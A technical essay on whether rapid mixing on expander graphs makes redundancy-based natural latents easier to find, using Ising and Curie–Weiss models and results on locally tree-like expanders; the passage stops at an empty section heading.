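# Whether rapid mixing on expander graphs makes redundancy-based natural latents easier to find

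## Natural latents, expander graphs and the argument for easier redundancy

A natural latent is a variable that captures what several parts of a system have in common. Any one part is enough to work out its value, and given that value, the parts carry no further information about each other. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer gives the same reading in every corner, and given that reading, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one corner carry no further information about the molecules in another.

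The concept of a natural latent comes from research on abstraction, which studies why different minds so often form the same concepts from the same world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who make identical predictions about some observables but explain the dependence between those observables with different hidden variables. One agent can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of the other's, whichever explanation the other has picked, if and only if hers is a natural latent. This makes natural latents safe to attach words to. Often no natural latent exists, so it matters which conditions produce one.

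The usual argument for natural latents depends on distance. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* states its formulas for variables that are "far away" from each other. In many physical systems, correlations fade with distance, and only a few bulk quantities, such as temperature, remain correlated over long distances. Expander graphs are sparse networks in which every node is a few hops from every other, so they have no long distances and the argument no longer applies. A possible reply is that these networks also mix very well, so any global information should spread everywhere and be recoverable from any small region. That would make natural latents easier to find on expanders.

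### Mediation and redundancy

For a system whose parts have states X₁, …, Xₙ, a latent is any additional variable Λ that has a joint distribution with them. A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions.

Mediation means that the parts are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Real systems satisfy this only roughly. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides, which measures in bits how much one distribution differs from another. For two parts, it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits of information one part gives about the other to an observer who already knows Λ.

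Strong redundancy means that every single part nearly fixes Λ:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i

Here H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the entropy of Λ that remains after seeing part i, and ε is a small tolerance. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with this property a redund, whether or not it also mediates. Weak redundancy asks for much less. It allows the observer to look at everything except one part:

H(Λ | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i

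where X₋ᵢ stands for all the parts other than Xᵢ. With only two parts the strong and weak conditions coincide. With many parts they come far apart, as some coin tosses show. Toss a million fair coins, sort them into 100,000 groups of ten, and let Λ record whether heads or tails won overall. Leave out any one group and the remaining coins still settle the winner, unless they are within ten of a tie, which happens less than 1% of the time. The weak redundancy error is therefore under 0.01 bits. Yet ten coins on their own reveal almost nothing about the winner, and the groups share no information whatever. Weak redundancy can hold simply because the system is big, and for that reason strong redundancy is the condition worth testing on a network.

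### What a redund has to draw on

*A visual guide to natural latents* restates the conditions in terms of mutual information, which is mathematically equivalent to the original form. In those terms it takes three lines to show that a redund can contain only what the parts share. Start from the identity

H(Λ) = I(Λ;X₁) + H(Λ|X₁)

What X₁ reveals about Λ cannot exceed what it reveals about Λ and X₂ together, so

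I(Λ;X₁) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)

The last term is at most H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that X₂ leaves. Putting these together gives

H(Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂)

Suppose Λ is a one-bit consensus, and each of two regions leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about it. Then the regions must have at least 0.9 bits of mutual information. If they have none, as with the coins, any variable that can be inferred this well from either region has hardly any entropy.

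A constant has zero entropy and can be recovered perfectly from any part, so the claim that a redund exists is trivial unless it comes with a lower bound on H(Λ). *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that the redundancy errors add up to nH(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) and that, among the best available latents, this sum can only rise as H(Λ) rises. The mediation error is largest when Λ is constant, where it equals the total correlation among the parts, and falls as Λ carries more information about them.

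The same three lines also yield the two-part case of the central theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, which they prove with diagrams: any mediator determines any redund. Let M be a mediator and repeat the derivation with M known throughout. The result is

H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂)

If M mediates well and Λ is a good redund, every term on the right-hand side is small, so M nearly determines Λ. Intuitively, any information present in both parts must also be in M, because M explains their dependence.

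The worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000, and the median result of each batch is recorded. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. The second batch determines the median of the first to within 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

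A natural latent is therefore both the largest redund and the smallest mediator, and any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. If a redund fails to mediate, other redunds may hold shared information that it lacks, and two agents may settle on different redunds. This matters for expanders because a network could easily improve redundancy while making mediation worse.

The bounds get worse as the number of parts increases, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables into chunks. For example, 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias satisfy only weak redundancy if each roll is a separate part, because any 999 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias but a single roll gives almost no information about it. Grouping the rolls into two blocks of 500 gives strong redundancy, because each block yields a decent estimate by itself. The errors also accumulate over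 two parts instead of 1,000. On a network, the equivalent of a block is a region, a small connected set of nodes treated as one part.

### The Ising model

To ask whether regions of a network reveal something global, one needs a probability distribution over the whole network. The simplest useful one is the Ising model, which physicists introduced as a picture of a magnet. Each node v carries a spin σᵥ, equal to +1 or −1, and the probability of a configuration is

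P(σ) = (1/Z) exp(β Σ σᵤσᵥ)

The sum runs over all edges uv of the graph, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each edge adds β to the exponent if its ends agree and subtracts β if they disagree, so neighbours tend to agree, and more strongly as β grows. At β = 0 the spins are independent fair coin flips.

The magnetization is the average of all the spins, and its sign shows which value is in the majority. On many graphs, the magnetization stays close to zero when β is below a threshold. Above the threshold, nearly all the probability sits in two separate groups of configurations, one with magnetization near some positive number m₀ and the other near −m₀. These groups, called phases, are equally likely by symmetry, so the phase carries one bit and is the natural candidate for a redund.

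How much one spin reveals about the phase depends on m₀. If m₀ = 0.6, a spin matches the phase 80% of the time, and observing it reduces the uncertainty about the phase from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. The phase is therefore a poor redund over single nodes. A region with many spins can indicate the phase far more reliably, provided that its spins do not all mismatch the phase at the same time.

A large two-dimensional grid behaves as the distance argument predicts. With weak coupling, distant chunks are nearly independent. With strong coupling, any large enough chunk shows the majority direction, and distant chunks are nearly independent given that direction. The majority direction, or phase, is therefore a natural latent over distant chunks. Neighbouring chunks also share local detail across their border, which is why the gap between chunks matters.

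### Expanders and the loss of distance

In *Expander graphs I*, Nielsen informally defines an expander as a graph in which every set of vertices connects to many vertices outside it. More exactly, a family of graphs with at most d edges per vertex is an expander family if, for some constant c > 0 that doesn't depend on graph size, every set S of up to half of a graph's vertices has at least c|S| edges leading out of it.

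Grids do not meet this condition. A 100 × 100 block in the middle of a large grid has 10,000 nodes and 400 outgoing edges, or 0.04 per node, and the ratio falls as the block grows. On an expander with c = 0.5, any set of 10,000 nodes has at least 5,000 outgoing edges. Enlarging the chunks therefore makes borders negligible on a grid but not on an expander.

In a graph with n nodes, each with at most d neighbors, nearly all pairs of nodes are at least about log n / log(d−1) hops apart. From any starting node, at most d nodes are one hop away, at most d(d−1) are two hops away, and the limit grows by a factor of d−1 with each further hop. For d = 3, at most 3·2ʳ − 2 nodes lie within r hops, counting the starting node. In a graph with a million nodes, at most 98,302 are therefore within 15 hops, so more than 90% are at least 16 hops away.

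Expansion also limits how far apart two nodes can be. Each hop grows a ball by at least a fraction c/d of its current size until it covers half the graph, which takes a number of hops proportional to log n. Two balls that each cover more than half the graph must overlap, so no two nodes can be further apart than a constant times log n. Growing a ball from 1% of the graph to 99% takes a number of hops that does not depend on n, so almost all nodes lie within a narrow band of distances from any given node. On a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, by contrast, distances run from 1 to 1,998.

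Barmpalias, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *The idemetric property*, study this concentration in general. They call a random graph model idemetric if the distance between two random nodes, divided by some function of n, tends to 1. Expanders of bounded degree satisfy a stronger version, in which most distances are within a constant of a common value. For sparse graphs, they also prove that this stronger version is equivalent to a weak form of expansion that concerns only balls. Distances are also concentrated in some real networks. Close to 60% of pairs of Facebook users are at distance 5 in the friendship network, and over 80% of pairs of actors in the Internet Movie Database are at distance 4 or 5.

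Some separation is still possible. In a million-node graph with d = 3, one can pick at least 325 nodes that are all more than 10 hops apart, because each pick rules out at most 3,070 candidates. The regions of radius 2 around them have gaps of at least 7 hops, but each region holds at most ten nodes, so together they cover about 0.3% of the graph. On a grid, blocks of side 100 with similar gaps would cover more than four fifths of it. On an expander, large sets cannot be kept far apart, however they are chosen. If each hop enlarges a set by at least half until the set covers half the graph, then any two sets that each contain 1% of the nodes are at most 20 hops apart, whatever the graph's size.

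This makes it harder to say where the parts come from. Wentworth's working assumption is that the causal structure of the world supplies them, with each part occupying a small patch of space and time. An agent's sensors and actuators sit in particular places, which more or less forces some division of this kind on it. Wentworth accepts that the patches could be coarser or finer, but expects locality to determine most of the division. On an expander, locality still picks out small regions, but no longer picks out large regions with empty space between them. The theorems still hold, because they do not require the observables to be separated in space or time, although Wentworth and Lorell typically picture them that way. But the usual reason for expecting mediation to hold no longer applies.

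### Three things that can mix

"Rapid mixing" could refer to any of three processes, and the case for redundancy changes with the choice.

Graph mixing concerns a random walk, which moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. On an expander with n nodes, the walker's position carries almost no information about its starting node after a number of steps proportional to log n. The exception is a graph on which the walk alternates between two halves, but adding occasional pauses fixes this. Expansion and fast graph mixing are nearly the same property, and both depend only on the graph, not on the spins.

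State mixing concerns a process that updates the spins, such as Glauber dynamics. Each step picks a random node and redraws its spin given its neighbours, choosing +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2βs)), where s is the sum of the neighbouring spins. The process has mixed once the current configuration carries almost no information about the starting one. At β = 0, this takes about n ln n updates on any graph, or 14 million for a million nodes, because redrawing every node at least once is enough.

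At large β, expansion has the opposite effect on the spins from the one it has on the walk. To get from mostly +1 to mostly −1, the process has to pass through a configuration that is evenly split. On an expander an even split has at least cn/2 disagreeing edges, and each of them multiplies the probability by e^(−2β) compared with full agreement. There are at most 2ⁿ even splits, so their total probability is at most

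2ⁿ · e^(−βcn) = e^(−(βc − ln 2)n)

For β above (ln 2)/c, this is exponentially small in n, and the switch takes exponentially long. The outgoing edges that make a random walk mix quickly also keep the spins trapped in one phase. A straight line down the middle of a 1,000 × 1,000 grid separates the two halves with 1,000 disagreeing edges, while any even split of a million-node expander with c = 0.5 has at least 250,000.

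After a moderate time, a Markov chain that mixes within a phase retains only the phase of its starting configuration. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a similar case, which they call timescale separation. They expect that if one component of a chain's state almost certainly stays fixed over T steps while the rest becomes thoroughly random, the fixed component is an approximate natural latent between the starting state and the state T steps later. The phase of an Ising model would be such a component. However, their example compares two moments, so it does not establish whether the phase is also a natural latent across regions at a single moment.

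If "mixing" means graph mixing, the premise is true of every expander, but it implies nothing about the spins until β is specified. If it means full state mixing, the premise counts against the conclusion, at least for redundancy over time. An early and a late configuration share almost no information, so by the inequality above, any variable that can be determined from each of them is nearly constant. Mixing within a phase is the interpretation that best supports the argument, but it assumes there is a phase to preserve, and expansion guarantees one only when the coupling is strong enough.

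### The argument step by step

No published work states the whole argument. Its parts come from research on natural latents and from the theory of expanders and spin systems, and in its most plausible form it runs like this:

1. The usual case for natural latents takes parts that are far from each other, so that local correlations die out and only global variables remain shared.
2. On an expander nearly all nodes are about log n hops apart, and large regions cannot be far from each other. Distance does not do the job.
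3. Because all paths are short and every set has many outgoing edges, influence from any place soon reaches every other place.
4. A large region therefore cannot hold out against the rest. Its many outgoing edges pull it back into line, and the system has one consensus instead of a patchwork of local ones.
5. Each small region is then a fair sample of the whole, and its average shows the global consensus or magnetization.
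6. So the global variable satisfies H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε over many small regions. It is a redund.
7. Natural latents that one looks for by way of redundancy are therefore easier to find on expanders than on graphs with ordinary distances.

Steps 1 and 2 are sound, given the counting above. Step 3 treats a property of the graph as a property of the spins. If the spins are independent coin flips on the nodes of an expander, the graph still mixes rapidly, but the regions share no information. Step 3 therefore needs the nodes to be coupled in a way that favours agreement. Other couplings can distribute a global variable across so many nodes that no small region reveals it, as error-correcting codes do by design.

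Step 4 identifies a real difference between expanders and grids. At large β, the energy needed for a set of spins to differ from the majority grows in proportion to the set's size on an expander, but only with the length of its border on a grid. This difference matters for large sets, whereas step 5 concerns regions of five or ten neighbouring nodes, which can still differ from the majority at a modest energy penalty. A theorem or a calculation has to settle whether the errors in these regions' spins are independent enough for the average of the spins to be informative.

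The move from step 6 to step 7 leaves out mediation. Even if steps 1 to 6 all hold, they establish only a redund, which is weaker than a natural latent, because a variable that can be recovered from every region may still not account for everything the regions share. There is some reason to worry that this will happen on an expander, where regions have large borders relative to their size and large regions cannot be far apart.

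### What "easier to find" could mean

The conclusion also contains a comparison, and four different questions can stand behind it.

One question is whether the variable exists in more cases. Expanders have a clear advantage over some graphs here. On a simple ring with β = 2, neighbouring spins disagree with probability about 0.018, so a ring of a million nodes breaks into about 18,000 stretches of matching spins, averaging 56 nodes each, and there is no global consensus for a region to reveal. Adding links to second and third neighbours makes the stretches longer but does not produce a phase in a large enough ring. On an expander with c = 0.5 and the same β, the counting argument shows that the probability of a minority larger than a third of the nodes vanishes as n grows. The advantage over a two-dimensional grid is less obvious, since the grid also has phases once β is above about 0.44.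 A fair comparison also has to hold the number of neighbours fixed, because extra neighbours strengthen a consensus whether or not the graph is an expander.

Another sense of "easier" is that fewer nodes are needed to reveal the variable. A phase can exist and still be hard to identify from a small region. With m₀ = 0.1, a single spin matches the phase only 55% of the time, and a region needs hundreds of nodes before its average reliably indicates the phase. Latents would be easier to find on an expander in this sense if smaller regions achieved the same ε.

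A third question is how soon the variable forms if the spins start out random, measured by the number of update steps before regions all over the network reflect one consensus. Short paths might reduce this number. Equilibrium distributions don't show how long this takes, because they only describe where the process ends up if it runs for long enough.

The last is how much work it takes to compute the variable, especially for an observer who does not know in advance to look at magnetization. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* offers one way to reduce this work. For a given entropy of Λ, both errors are smallest when Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) is largest, so a search can optimize one objective instead of two. Another proposed method is to resample the system repeatedly. Expansion can hinder an observer who learns about the system by running Glauber dynamics on it. Started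 from all +1 at strong coupling, the process stays in the + phase for a time exponential in n. The observer sees regions that agree perfectly about a variable that never changes, and cannot tell from the data that the variable could have taken another value.

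## Exact calculation where every node interacts with every other

On the complete graph, every node has an edge to every other, so a random walk's position after one step is almost independent of where it started. If good mixing makes a global variable easy to read from small regions, the effect should appear here. The Ising model on this graph is called the Curie–Weiss model. Its probabilities depend only on how many spins are +1, so nearly everything about it can be calculated. *Statistical Mechanics of Lattice Systems* (Friedli and Velenik, 2017) treats models of this kind as a first approximation to more realistic ones.

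Dembo and Montanari (2009), in *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs*, introduce the model through a story about opinions. Each of n people holds one of two opinions. At each step a random person looks at the balance of opinion among the others. Someone who disagrees with their majority switches. Someone who agrees with it switches only with probability exp(−2β|M|/n), where M is the number of others who hold one opinion minus the number who hold the other. In the long run the probability of a configuration is

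P(σ) = (1/Z) exp((β/n) Σ σᵤσᵥ)

with the sum running over all pairs. Dividing by n keeps the total influence on each person bounded as the population grows. Here β therefore measures the combined pull of everyone else, whereas on a sparse graph it measures the pull of a single neighbour.

### Why two phases appear above β = 1

Let m be the magnetization. The sum over pairs equals nm²/2 times n, minus a constant, so every configuration with magnetization m has a weight proportional to exp(nβm²/2). The number of such configurations is roughly exp(nS(m)), where

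S(m) = −((1+m)/2) ln((1+m)/2) − ((1−m)/2) ln((1−m)/2)

Multiplying the weight by the number gives

P(m) ≈ exp(nφ(m)) / Z, with φ(m) = βm²/2 + S(m)

The first term of φ rewards agreement. The second rewards balance, because far more configurations are evenly split than lopsided. As n multiplies φ, nearly all the probability collects where φ is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives βm = artanh(m), or

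m = tanh(βm)

The same equation follows from considering one person. If the others have magnetization m, this person's average spin is tanh(βm). Everyone is in the same position, so m = tanh(βm).

Zero always solves the equation. The curve tanh(βm) has slope β at zero and then flattens, so it meets the line m again only if β is above 1. The second derivative of φ at zero is β − 1, so zero is the peak of φ when β is below 1 and a dip between two peaks when β is above 1. Those peaks, at m₀ and −m₀, are the two phases.

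At β = 1.2, starting from m = 1 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 0.834, 0.762, 0.723 and so on, down to m₀ ≈ 0.659. The peaks of φ are about 0.024 higher than the dip. Because n multiplies this difference, an exactly even split in a population of 1,000 is already tens of billions of times less likely than the most likely count. Dembo and Montanari prove that balanced states are exponentially rare for every β above 1.

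### Reading the majority from a few spins

Here Λ is the sign of the magnetization. At β = 1.2, a single spin matches Λ with probability (1 + 0.659)/2, or 83%, so observing one spin leaves 0.66 bits of uncertainty about Λ.

Larger regions identify the phase much more reliably if their spins err independently. *When does the chaos in the Curie-Weiss model stop to propagate?* (Jalowy, Kabluchko and colleagues, 2023) proves that they very nearly do if the region's share of all nodes tends to zero. The joint distribution of the region's spins then approaches an even mixture of two sets of independent biased coins, one for each phase. This holds for any choice of nodes, because all nodes on the complete graph are interchangeable.

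Independence reduces the question to a binomial calculation. The table gives the results at β = 1.2 for an observer who takes a majority vote within the region. The last column is an upper bound on H(Λ|Xᵢ), the binary entropy of the vote's error probability.

| Spins in region | Vote is wrong | Uncertainty about the sign, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.66 bits |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.23 bits |
| 11 | 0.52% | 0.047 bits |
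| 21 | 0.023% | 0.0032 bits |
| 31 | 0.0011% | 0.0002 bits |

An observer who counts the votes does even better, because a 6–5 result is less reliable than a 10–1 result. For 11 spins, counting lowers the average uncertainty to about 0.024 bits.

A short count shows that the error falls exponentially. Let p be the probability that a spin matches the majority and q = 1 − p. Any particular pattern in which at least half of the s spins are wrong has probability at most (pq)^(s/2), and there are at most 2ˢ patterns. Since 4pq = 1 − m₀²,

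P(vote is wrong) ≤ (1 − m₀²)^(s/2)

At β = 1.2, the bound shrinks by a quarter with each additional spin. It shrinks much more slowly at β = 1.05, where m₀ is only 0.37 and a region needs about 45 spins to match the accuracy of 11 spins at β = 1.2. Once the network is large, its size hardly matters, and 11 spins identify the majority of a billion nodes as accurately as the majority of a million.

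### What regions share beyond the majority

So the sign is a good redund. Whether it is also a mediator depends on how much information two regions still share once the sign is known.

They share a little, because the magnetization is not exactly m₀ within a phase. Jalowy and colleagues give its variance as v²/n, where

v² = (1 − m₀²) / (1 − β(1 − m₀²))

At β = 1.2 this makes v² about 1.77. If the spins were independent within the phase, v² would be 1 − m₀², or 0.57. The excess comes from a small positive covariance between every pair of spins, equal to (1.77 − 0.57)/n. Dividing by the variance of one spin gives a correlation of about 2.1/n. If the sign is unknown, the correlation between two spins is about 0.43 at any network size.

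For two regions of s spins each, the correlation between their totals given the sign is about 2.1s/n. A weak correlation ρ corresponds to about ρ²/(2 ln 2) bits of mutual information. Given the sign, two regions of 11 spins therefore share about 0.0004 bits in a network of 1,000 nodes and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits in a network of a million. The mediation error falls as 1/n², so the sign is very close to a natural latent over a few small regions in a large network.

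With many regions, these tiny dependences add up. If regions of 11 nodes cover the whole million-node network, the total mediation error given the sign is about 0.71 bits, and it stays near that value however large the network becomes. The error comes from the spread of the overall total, which is about three times as variable as it would be under independence. By comparison, the regions have a total correlation of about 89,000 bits, nearly all of which comes from the sign being repeated across regions. If the regions cover only 1% of the network, the error drops to about 0.0002 bits.

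Large regions also share information beyond the sign. Given the sign, two halves of the network still have about 0.22 bits of mutual information at any large n, because each half roughly indicates where the overall magnetization lies within its phase.

### The sign and the exact magnetization

The exact magnetization does not work as a redund, even though it contains the sign and also accounts for the fluctuation that the sign leaves unexplained.

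At β = 1.2, the mean of s spins estimates the magnetization with a standard error of about 0.75/√s. For 11 spins the error is 0.23, small enough to distinguish +0.659 from −0.659 but not much else. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 5,700 spins. But in a network of a million spins, the magnetization within a phase varies by only about 0.0013, so even that estimate adds almost nothing to knowing the phase.

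Given the sign, the exact total of a million spins still has about 11.4 bits of entropy. Observing a region of 11 spins reduces this by about 0.00002 bits, and observing a tenth of all the nodes reduces it by about 0.2 bits. The error in inferring the sign falls exponentially with s because the sign has two well-separated values, whereas the exact total has thousands of plausible values close together, and distinguishing them takes a sizeable share of the network.

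The exact total does not mediate perfectly either. In *When does propagation of chaos in the critical Curie-Weiss model stop?*, Gantert, Löwe and Schnappinger (2026) note that, given the total, every arrangement with that many +1 spins is equally likely, so the spins in a region are like balls drawn without replacement. A +1 in one region leaves fewer for the others, which creates a correlation of −1/(n−1) between any two spins.

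An exact mediator does exist for every n. Liggett, Steif and Tóth (2007), in *Statistical mechanical systems on complete graphs, infinite exchangeability, finite extensions*, describe the model as an average of distributions in which all spins are independent. One way to see this uses an identity that turns the squared magnetization in the exponent into an integral over a hidden field x:

exp(nβm²/2) = √(nβ/2π) ∫ exp(−nβx²/2 + nβxm) dx

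Since nm is the sum of the spins, the integrand splits into one factor per spin, so given x the spins are independent, each with average tanh(βx). The field x behaves like the magnetization with some added noise, and lies near m₀ or −m₀. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that any mediator determines any redund implies that the field must nearly determine the majority sign. It does, because the sign of x almost always matches the majority. But small regions don't determine the exact value of x any better than they determine the exact total.

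### Below and at the threshold

On the same graph with β lowered to 0.5, φ has its only peak at zero, and the magnetization of a million spins is typically within a few thousandths of zero. One side still has a majority, but only by chance, and a vote among 11 spins matches that majority about 50.15% of the time.

A region of s spins gives about 1.4s/n bits about the exact total. For 11 spins in a million, that is about 0.00002 bits out of 11.5. The majority remains a weak redund, as it was for the coin tosses.

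No cleverer choice of variable would help. Wilms, Vidal and colleagues (2011), in *Finite-temperature mutual information in a simple phase transition*, calculated the mutual information between two parts that together make up the whole network. With β scaled as it is here, and one part holding a fraction τ of the nodes, their formula for β below 1 simplifies to

I = ½ log₂(1 + β²τ(1−τ)/(1−β))

At β = 0.5, a region with 1% of the nodes has only 0.0036 bits of mutual information with the rest of the network, so it has at most that much with any other single region. Because a redund can contain only what the parts share, any variable that can be read reliably from two such regions is close to constant.

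Raising only the coupling, from β = 0.5 to β = 1.2, leaves the graph's mixing speed unchanged, but small regions go from sharing practically nothing to sharing a global bit.

The borderline case, β = 1, separates redundancy from mediation. Gantert and colleagues show that the magnetization there is typically of order n^(−1/4), which is much larger than for independent spins but still tends to zero as n grows. The sampling error in a region of s spins is about 1/√s, which is comparable to the magnetization when s is near √n. They prove that regions much smaller than √n look like fair coin flips, while the distribution of much larger regions becomes completely distinguishable from that of fair coin flips. In a network of a million spins, the change happens at a region size of around 1,000.

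The sign can usually be inferred from a region well above this size, even if the region contains a vanishing share of the network. But the region also gives some information about the size of the imbalance, which varies widely at β = 1. Wilms and colleagues find that the mutual information between two large parts grows as ¼ log₂ n, so multiplying the network's size by 16 adds one bit. The sign can account for only one bit in total. At the threshold, the sign is therefore a redund over large enough regions but a poor mediator between them.

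### What the complete graph leaves out

Above β = 1, this model supports the central steps of the argument for easier redundancy, and mediation also holds to a close approximation over a few regions. However, these results depend partly on the complete graph having no geometry.

All pairs of nodes are one hop apart, so the calculation cannot test whether regions need a gap between them, or whether neighbouring regions share local detail that distant ones do not. Regions also have no sparse boundaries. In a network of a million nodes, a region of 11 has 55 internal edges and about 11 million outgoing ones, all equally strong. The spins in the region follow the population and barely influence each other, so their errors are almost independent.

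Dembo and Montanari also count random regular graphs, in which every node has the same small number of neighbours, as mean-field models, because they lack the geometry of a grid. But a small region's edges are divided between internal and outgoing very differently than when every node interacts with every other. If every node has three neighbours, a connected region of 11 nodes has at least 10 internal edges and at most 13 outgoing ones. A node that departs from the majority can then make its neighbours more likely to depart too, so 11 adjacent spins may give less information about the majority than 11 independent ones.

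## Theorems on reading the global phase from small regions of an expander

The global phase can be read from small regions on a large class of sparse expanders, even though errors at neighbouring spins are no longer independent. The proofs show exactly what expansion contributes.

The class consists of expanders that are locally tree-like. A sequence of graphs is locally tree-like if, for every fixed radius t, the share of nodes whose ball of radius t contains no cycle tends to 1 as the graphs grow. Random regular graphs are locally tree-like, and with d ≥ 3 neighbours per node they are also expanders with high probability.

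### Two laws on the infinite tree

A typical node of such a graph has the same surroundings, out to any fixed distance, as a node of the infinite tree where every node has d neighbours. We can fix every spin on the outermost layer of a large ball in this tree at +1 and draw the remaining spins from the Ising model. As the ball's radius grows, the distribution of the spins near the centre converges to a limit called the plus law. Fixing the outermost spins at −1 gives the minus law.

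Whether the two laws differ depends on θ = tanh β. An edge passes on a fraction θ of a small bias, and each node collects bias from d − 1 neighbours further out. If (d−1)θ ≤ 1, the influence of the outermost layer fades toward the centre and the two laws coincide. If (d−1)θ > 1, the influence persists, and the central spin has average m > 0 under the plus law and −m under the minus law.

Other arrangements of the distant spins produce other laws, uncountably many when (d−1)θ > 1, and it is not obvious which laws describe a neighbourhood in a large finite graph. Montanari, Mossel and Sly (2012), in *The weak limit of Ising models on locally tree-like graphs*, proved that on any sequence of d-regular graphs that looks locally like the tree, the neighbourhood of almost every node follows an even mixture of the plus and minus laws. If the graphs are also expanders and the magnetization is conditioned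 to be positive, the neighbourhood of almost every node follows the plus law alone.

The weaker statement does not need expansion, but it guarantees only that each region shows some phase, which may be a local one. The paper's example is a graph made of r identical copies with no edges between them. Each copy may itself be an excellent expander, but it settles into its own phase, and the sign of the total depends on which phase most copies are in. With 101 large copies, a given copy agrees with the global majority only 54% of the time. A region inside it may therefore identify the copy's phase almost perfectly and still leave 0.995 bits of uncertainty about the global sign. Montanari and colleagues note that a similar construction works if a few edges join the copies in a cycle, so a connected graph can have the same problem.

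### The step that needs expansion

The proof first computes the average rate at which neighbours agree from the derivative of log Z with respect to β, where Z is the model's normalizing constant. For tree-like graphs, the limit of (1/n) log Z has an explicit formula, and differentiating it shows that neighbours in the graph agree exactly as often as under the plus law.

On the infinite tree, the plus and minus laws have the highest rate of agreement of any law compatible with the Ising model, and only mixtures of the two match it. The neighbourhoods in the graph must therefore follow such a mixture, with weight 1 − q on the plus law and q on the minus law. Flipping every spin leaves the model unchanged, so q = ½ if nothing is known about the magnetization.

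Knowing that the magnetization is positive breaks this symmetry, and q could then be anything from 0 to ½. The proof uses expansion only at this step. A minus node is one where the average spin within some radius ℓ is below −δ, for a small positive δ. If q were above zero, a fixed share of the nodes would be minus nodes. They could not be nearly all of the nodes, because the spins sum to a positive number. On an expander, the number of edges between minus nodes and other nodes would then have to be proportional to n.

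However, such edges become rare as ℓ grows. Almost every large ball has a positive average under the plus law and a negative one under the minus law, so the averages around two neighbours rarely differ in sign. The two counts contradict each other unless q = 0.

This proves that a large region of an expander cannot stay in the opposite phase from the rest. It does not rule out small groups of opposite spins, which also occur under the plus law. Montanari and colleagues also show that, on expanders with positive magnetization, any quantity that depends only on a node's neighbourhood has nearly the same average over all nodes in almost every configuration. The share of regions that point the wrong way is one such average, so it is also nearly the same in almost every configuration.

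### How well a region identifies the sign

Let Λ again be the sign of the magnetization. To show that Λ can be inferred from a ball, Montanari and colleagues compare the ball's average spin with m. Under the plus law, the covariance between two spins falls exponentially with the distance between them, and most pairs of nodes in a large ball are far apart. The ball's average therefore converges to m under the plus law and to −m under the minus law. So for every ε > 0 there is a radius t such that, on large enough expanders of this kind, almost every ball of radius t satisfies H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε. Λ is a redund over such balls whenever (d−1)θ > 1.

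The tree structure also allows an exact calculation for any particular region. Suppose one edge leads out of the region, and remove it. The spin at its outer end then has some average h under the plus law, which for d = 3 solves

h = 2θh / (1 + θ²h²), so h² = (2θ − 1)/θ²

Everything beyond that edge affects the region exactly as if it added a push of strength u = artanh(θh) towards +1 on the spin at the inner end. Under the minus law the push has the same strength in the opposite direction. When the probability of the region's spins under the plus law is divided by their probability under the minus law, the contributions of the internal edges cancel, leaving

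P(spins | plus) / P(spins | minus) = exp(2u Σ oᵥσᵥ)

where oᵥ is the number of edges that lead from node v out of the region. The best way to infer the sign is thus a vote in which each spin counts in proportion to its outgoing edges. In a ball, only the outermost layer has any. Once those spins are known, the interior adds nothing.

For d = 3 and θ = 0.6 (β ≈ 0.69), h ≈ 0.745 and m ≈ 0.894, and each outgoing edge with a +1 at its inner end multiplies the odds in favour of the plus phase by 2.62. A single node has three outgoing edges, so a +1 there gives odds of about 18 to 1. The table shows the results of applying the rule to whole balls, with ties broken at random.

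| Radius of ball | Nodes | Sign is wrong | Uncertainty about the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.3% | 0.30 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.10 bits |
| 2 | 10 | 0.40% | 0.014 bits |
| 3 | 22 | 0.009% | 0.0003 bits |

Ten independent spins with the same magnetization would give the wrong majority only about 0.004% of the time, so the dependence between neighbours noticeably raises the error rate. If a spin departs from the majority, each of its neighbours also does so with probability 37%, compared with 5.3% for a node chosen at random. Minority spins therefore form clusters, and a cluster can cover much of a small ball.

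Even so, the error falls exponentially with the size of the region. The probability of a wrong inference is half the sum, over all configurations of the region, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, and in that product the outside pushes cancel. Summing over the region's nodes one at a time, from the ends inwards, gives

P(sign is wrong) ≤ ½ √(1 − m²) · r^(s−1), with r = √((1 − h²)/(1 − θ²h²))

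for any connected, cycle-free region of s nodes. At θ = 0.6 the factor r is 0.745, so the bound shrinks by about a quarter with each additional node. For independent spins with the same m it would shrink by more than half. A connected region of 11 nodes has an error of at most 1.2% whatever its shape, and a ball of radius 4 has an error below one in two million.

Closer to the threshold, a region has to be much larger. At θ = 0.52 the magnetization is 0.54 and the bound shrinks by only 6% per node, so it takes about 50 nodes to bring the bound down to 2%. At θ = 0.5 and below there is no phase to identify, even though the graph's expansion is unchanged.

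By the theorem, these figures are the exact limits for almost all cycle-free regions of a fixed size as the expander grows. For a particular graph they are only estimates, because the theorem gives no rate of convergence. In a random 3-regular graph with a million nodes and positive magnetization, the outer layer should have a negative majority in roughly 1,000 of the million balls of radius 2, and a tie in about 6,000.

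### Graphs with unequal numbers of neighbours

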